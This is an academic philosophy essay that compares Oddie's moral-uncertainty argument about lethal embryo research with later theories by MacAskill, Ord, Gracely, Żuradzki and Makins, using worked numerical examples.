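Oddie concludes that lethal or risky experiments on embryos are justified only if similar experiments on unwilling persons would be justified for comparable goods. He thinks the burden of proof falls "very heavily on one side of the debate" because the possible evil is so much larger than the good. Moderate agnostics must side with people who think embryos have the moral status of persons.

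Oddie expects committed defenders of research to resist in one of two ways. They may take the argument to confirm their assumption that embryos have negligible moral weight, or they may begin to suspect that the blanket ban on lethal experiments on unwilling persons is unjustified. Few people will want to give up that ban. It is easier to hold that embryos have negligible weight, because the estimated weight only has to be below g/l, not zero. That threshold is 1/10 if the evil is ten times as great as the good, and 1/1,000 if it is a thousand times as great.

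## How the argument compares with later theories of moral uncertainty

Oddie's verdict on embryos depends on his rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Other philosophers have since examined such rules in much more detail. In their 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule very close to his, but they warn against drawing quick practical conclusions from it, and some of their warnings apply to embryo research.

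### Averaging over moral theories

The rule proposed by MacAskill and colleagues is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average of its choiceworthiness across theories, with each theory weighted by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. MacAskill and colleagues call an option appropriate if no alternative has a higher expected choiceworthiness, and they think a rational and morally conscientious person would choose such an option.

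Suppose two moral theories agree about everything except how much an embryo matters. Experimenting has a choiceworthiness of g − l on the first theory and g on the second. For someone with credence p in the first theory and 1 − p in the second, the expected choiceworthiness is g − pl, which is Oddie's formula. So when moral theories share a scale, maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommends the same acts as Oddie's rule.

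Oddie assumes a single scale of value, on which the embryo's weight is unknown. MacAskill and colleagues start with whole moral theories, which may not share a scale. Some theories may only rank options, without any measure of how much better one is than another. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord suggest treating absolute prohibitions as rankings of this kind and using a variant of the Borda count, a voting system in which an option scores points for each alternative it beats.

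With only two options, that amounts to a vote weighted by credence. If someone has a credence of 0.4 in an absolute ban on embryo experiments and 0.6 in a view that ranks experimenting above doing nothing, the vote favours experimenting. Oddie would represent the ban by a very large l and reach the opposite verdict, so his argument works only if the evil has a size as well as a rank.

MacAskill and colleagues are also open to a risk-averse rule, provided it is the right rule for factual uncertainty too. Such a rule would make embryo research harder to justify. If g is 100 and l is 1,000, experimenting leads to either a gain of 100 or a loss of 900, while not experimenting is safe.

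### Following the most probable theory

Edward Gracely proposed in 1996 that a person act on the moral theory she finds most probable, an approach MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Theory. If p is 0.4, the most probable view is that the embryo has no moral weight, so My Favorite Theory permits the research. But with g at 100 and l at 1,000, Oddie's estimate is 100 − 400, or −300, so he would forbid it.

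MacAskill and colleagues object that the verdict depends on how finely we divide up the theories. Suppose the person realises that she has been treating two different reasons for giving the embryo no weight as one: that a being matters only once it can feel, and that it matters only once it is aware of itself. If she finds these equally probable, she gives each a credence of 0.3. Her favourite theory is now that the embryo has a person's weight, at 0.4, so the research is forbidden, even though her total credence that the embryo has no weight is still 0.6.

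Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as one if she is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. But these two would disagree about newborn babies, and almost any two theories disagree about something. Her credence would be split among a huge number of theories, so her "favourite" might be one she is almost certain is false.

She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible, which MacAskill and colleagues call My Favorite Option. This avoids the problem of counting theories, but following it is as reckless here as it was with the sick child, because at p = 0.4 it still permits the research, however large l is. Oddie, like MacAskill and colleagues, is surely right that the stakes should count as well as the probabilities.

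### Susan and the chimpanzee

MacAskill and colleagues use a case resembling Oddie's sick monkey to illustrate the need to weigh stakes. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would restore Anne to half of full welfare, or cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive with slightly less than half of full welfare. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

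| Option | Chimpanzees do not matter | Chimpanzees matter equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, yet it is clearly what Susan should do. Oddie's monkey case doesn't show this, because there are only two ways to treat the monkey and each is better on one view. His parent who gives the safe drug A knowingly chooses an option that isn't the best, but only because of doubt about the facts. Susan's case combines the moral uncertainty of the monkey case with the parent's knowing choice of an option that isn't the best.

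It also suggests looking for middle courses in embryo research. Suppose a country restricted research to a few very promising experiments, keeping 60 of the 100 units of good while cutting the possible evil from 1,000 to 100. This is 40 units worse than unrestricted research if embryos do not matter, and 40 units worse than a ban if they matter as much as persons. But for someone evenly divided between the views, its expected value is 60 − 50, or 10, compared with −400 for unrestricted research and 0 for a ban. Oddie's inequality gives the same answer if we apply it to each experiment separately, though he discusses the choice as one between experimenting and not experimenting.

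MacAskill and colleagues also let Susan pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will conclude about chimpanzees after long reflection. If the letter were certain to be right, she could choose the best option on the true view, which would raise her average from 73.5 to 75. We can therefore estimate the value of moral inquiry. For an evenly divided person with g at 100 and l at 1,000, learning the embryo's true weight would be worth 50, because half the time the person would learn that the experiment was worth doing and gain 100. Oddie leaves such inquiry out of the calculation and says only that the person's ignorance must not be culpable. Including it might help with the circularity he worries about, since whether to inquire further becomes one more choice under uncertainty.

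### What later authors took from Oddie

Oddie wrote when little had been published on moral uncertainty. James Hudson's "Subjectivization in Ethics" had appeared in 1989, but Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* did not appear until 2000. Alexander Guerrero's "Don't Know, Don't Kill" followed in 2007, and Dan Moller's "Abortion and Moral Risk" in 2011. Even in 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles in modern times that dealt with the topic at length.

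MacAskill and Ord list Oddie among the philosophers who have suggested that there are norms for acting under moral uncertainty, although they date his chapter to 1995 and give the wrong publisher. MacAskill and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgements and cite him on embryo destruction in their chapter on practical ethics. So they knew his work, but they didn't necessarily get their rule from him, since anyone who knows standard decision theory could think of extending it to moral doubt.

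They also cite his chapter as an example of the moral uncertainty argument against abortion, which is misleading. Oddie sets abortion aside because it involves the woman's rights over her own body and because lethal experiments can be worse than ordinary killings. He adds that Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion supports a right to remove the foetus, but not a right to ensure its death. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and would bear the burdens of pregnancy, childbirth and separation from her child. Oddie's calculation includes no comparable burdens.

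### Other moral doubts that bear on the choice

Lockhart thought the argument from uncertainty made much philosophical discussion of abortion unnecessary for practical purposes. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, because someone who takes one moral doubt into account should take the others into account too. For example, someone who avoids meat because animals might matter should also consider views on which it is good to bring happy animals into existence. Buying meat from well-treated cows or sheep leads farmers to raise more of them, so whether vegetarianism is the safer choice depends on how probable those views are.

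Embryo research raises a similar complication, because many people believe that killing is much worse than letting die, but few can be certain of it. Suppose that g is 100 if a death that researchers fail to prevent is far less bad than a killing, and 10,000 if the two are equally bad. For someone who thinks the probability that they are equally bad is 1/10, the average g is 1,090. This is well above the 500 needed to justify the experiment if l is 1,000 and p is 1/2.

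But the same doubt makes it more important to spend money well. MacAskill and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that about $3,200 does as much good as saving a child's life. At that price, a research programme costing $32 million would spend money that could save 10,000 children. If letting them die is as bad as killing them, the cost of the research might matter more than the embryos. Oddie's decision to ignore costs may therefore favour research more than it appears to.

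Research into infertility also leads to the birth of more people. That is good on some views, neutral on others, and bad on the view that the world is overpopulated. Oddie's two columns leave out much that a morally uncertain person would have to consider, though none of this refutes his rule.

### Two ways to set the scale

MacAskill and colleagues also point out that there is more than one way to compare two moral views. Suppose someone has always thought that human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, and now wonders whether they matter equally. That could mean that animals matter much more than she thought, or that humans matter much less. Eating meat risks a grave wrong in the first case but only a very slight one in the second, so the argument for vegetarianism depends on which she has in mind.

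The same choice arises for embryos. Let g be 100, l be 1,000 and p be 1/2. On the view that embryos matter as much as persons, we can either raise the embryo to a person's worth, as Oddie does, or suppose that persons matter a thousand times less than they do on the other view. In the second case, the evil of killing an embryo in an experiment falls from 1,000 to 1, and the good of curing people falls from 100 to 0.1.

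| How the scale is set | Value if embryos do not matter | Value if they matter equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos raised to a person's worth | 100 | −900 | −400 |
| Persons lowered a thousandfold | 100 | −0.9 | about +50 |

Oddie has a good reply. His agent is sure what persons are worth and how terrible it is to experiment lethally on an unwilling adult. She is unsure only whether doing it to an embryo is equally terrible. MacAskill and colleagues themselves say that when two views differ on a single issue, the obvious way to compare them is to keep everything else the same. They also suggest asking which feelings would fit a change of view. Someone who became convinced that embryos matter as much as persons would normally be horrified by what happens to embryos, and it would be strange if she instead became less troubled by murder.

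However, this reply needs more than the definition of moral weight. A weight of 1 means only that the embryo and the person matter equally, which is true in both rows of the table. Oddie also needs l to have the same value whichever view is correct. Someone who suspects that consciousness and reason add nothing to a being's value might doubt this. She might conclude that embryos and adults are equal because adults have less value than she had supposed.

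Even she would usually have to side with Oddie if she were unsure which row is right. As MacAskill and colleagues note, the comparison with higher stakes tends to dominate unless its probability is very small. With these figures, the research is justified only if she gives the upper row a probability below about 11 per cent, on the assumption that embryos and persons matter equally. So the possibility of a second scale makes little difference to Oddie's argument unless someone is nearly sure that scale is right.

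### Żuradzki's objections

Twenty years after Oddie's chapter, Żuradzki wrote that he found it surprising that nobody, to his knowledge, had analysed this type of argument in detail for embryo research. He does not cite Oddie, nor does Oddie appear in a later paper where Żuradzki lists work applying moral uncertainty to killing, abortion and embryo research. Żuradzki therefore seems to have reached the question independently.

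Żuradzki concludes that moral uncertainty cannot justify limits on promising embryo research, partly because abandoning the research may itself be gravely wrong, which would leave no morally safe choice. He quotes two supporters of stem cell research, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu, who warn of "thousands, perhaps millions, of avoidable deaths" if scientists do not pursue it.

This is a strong objection to safety first, but Oddie already counts the lost benefits as g. His inequality stays the same whether we call them a gain from experimenting or a loss from abandoning the research, so the objection amounts to claiming that g is very large. If l is 1,000 and p is 1/2, the objection succeeds when g is above 500. Anyone who makes it must also accept Oddie's consequence that a good twice as large would justify lethal experiments on unwilling people.

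Żuradzki's other objection is that opponents and supporters of the research have no common measure of moral loss. Opponents think killing is far worse, perhaps infinitely worse, than letting people die of diseases that research might have cured. Supporters think that embryos hardly matter and that it would be very wrong to let people die to protect them. Żuradzki sees no standpoint outside both doctrines from which to compare the losses.

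Żuradzki considers a principle from Lockhart for setting a common scale, which treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. He rightly rejects it because the stakes can be higher on one theory than on another. Killing embryos might be among the worst things a person could do on one theory, while abandoning research is a much less serious wrong on the other. With only two options, Lockhart's principle would permit the research whenever p was below 1/2, just as My Favorite Option does.

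The lack of a common measure is a serious problem for someone torn between Catholic moral theology and utilitarianism. It is much less serious for Oddie's agent, who has one set of values with one gap in it. Even views with different values may sometimes be comparable. Hudson thought that pleasure and self-realisation obviously could not be compared. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Rebecca, who is unsure which of the two makes a life go well. She can have either one to the full with almost none of the other, or nearly all of both, giving up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. She should clearly choose the third life. But embryo research offers no such easy compromise, and such an extreme example gives little help with closer choices.

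Żuradzki does accept the argument from uncertainty when there is no moral reason in favour of the act. He thinks it would rule out destroying embryos for fun, even for someone 99 per cent sure that they do not matter. In Oddie's terms, g is then 0, so any positive p is enough to rule the act out.

### Does the comparison with factual doubt need repair?

Makins (2025) returns to the problem of a common measure in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, published in the philosophy journal *Ergo*. He criticizes the view that people should handle moral doubt as they handle factual doubt, but he wants to repair it rather than abandon it. One of his objections is that many moral codes contain no numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, do not specify how much worse one sin is than another. Another is that a very improbable theory can dominate a decision if enough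 is at stake according to that theory.

His example of a lottery winner shows why the scale matters. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in a view on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to family is worth 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a view on which the values are 40 and 60. The weighted averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for family. If we divide both numbers on the first view by 100, giving to the charity is still worth 100 times as much as giving to family on that view, but the averages become 28 and about 36, so the winner should give the money to family. Nothing within either view determines which set of numbers is correct.

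Makins proposes that people ask how much they would want each option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The strength of their own desires then supplies a common scale. This might work well as an account of rational choice, but Oddie wants to know what researchers are morally justified in doing. An embryologist who cared little about morality and a great deal about her career might find it rational to experiment even if she thought embryos probably mattered as much as persons. Makins accepts that such a person could be open to moral criticism without being irrational in his sense. Oddie therefore cannot let a researcher's weak concern for embryos reduce l.

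### Embryo-like cells and brain organoids

Biologists can now make other things whose moral status is uncertain. According to Żuradzki, in 2008 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith extended its argument from doubt to the products of several techniques, including human parthenogenesis, in which an egg starts to develop without sperm. On Oddie's rule, whether scientists may destroy these products would depend on how much moral weight the products probably have.

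One can apply the same reasoning to brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. The doubt here is partly factual, about whether organoids can feel anything, and partly moral, about how much that would matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1/20 chance that an organoid can feel, and that it would have a tenth of a person's moral weight if it can and none if it can't. Its estimated weight is then 1/200. With l at 1,000, an experiment that destroyed it would need to produce a good of more than 5. If new evidence raised the chance of feeling to 1/2, the good would have to exceed 50.
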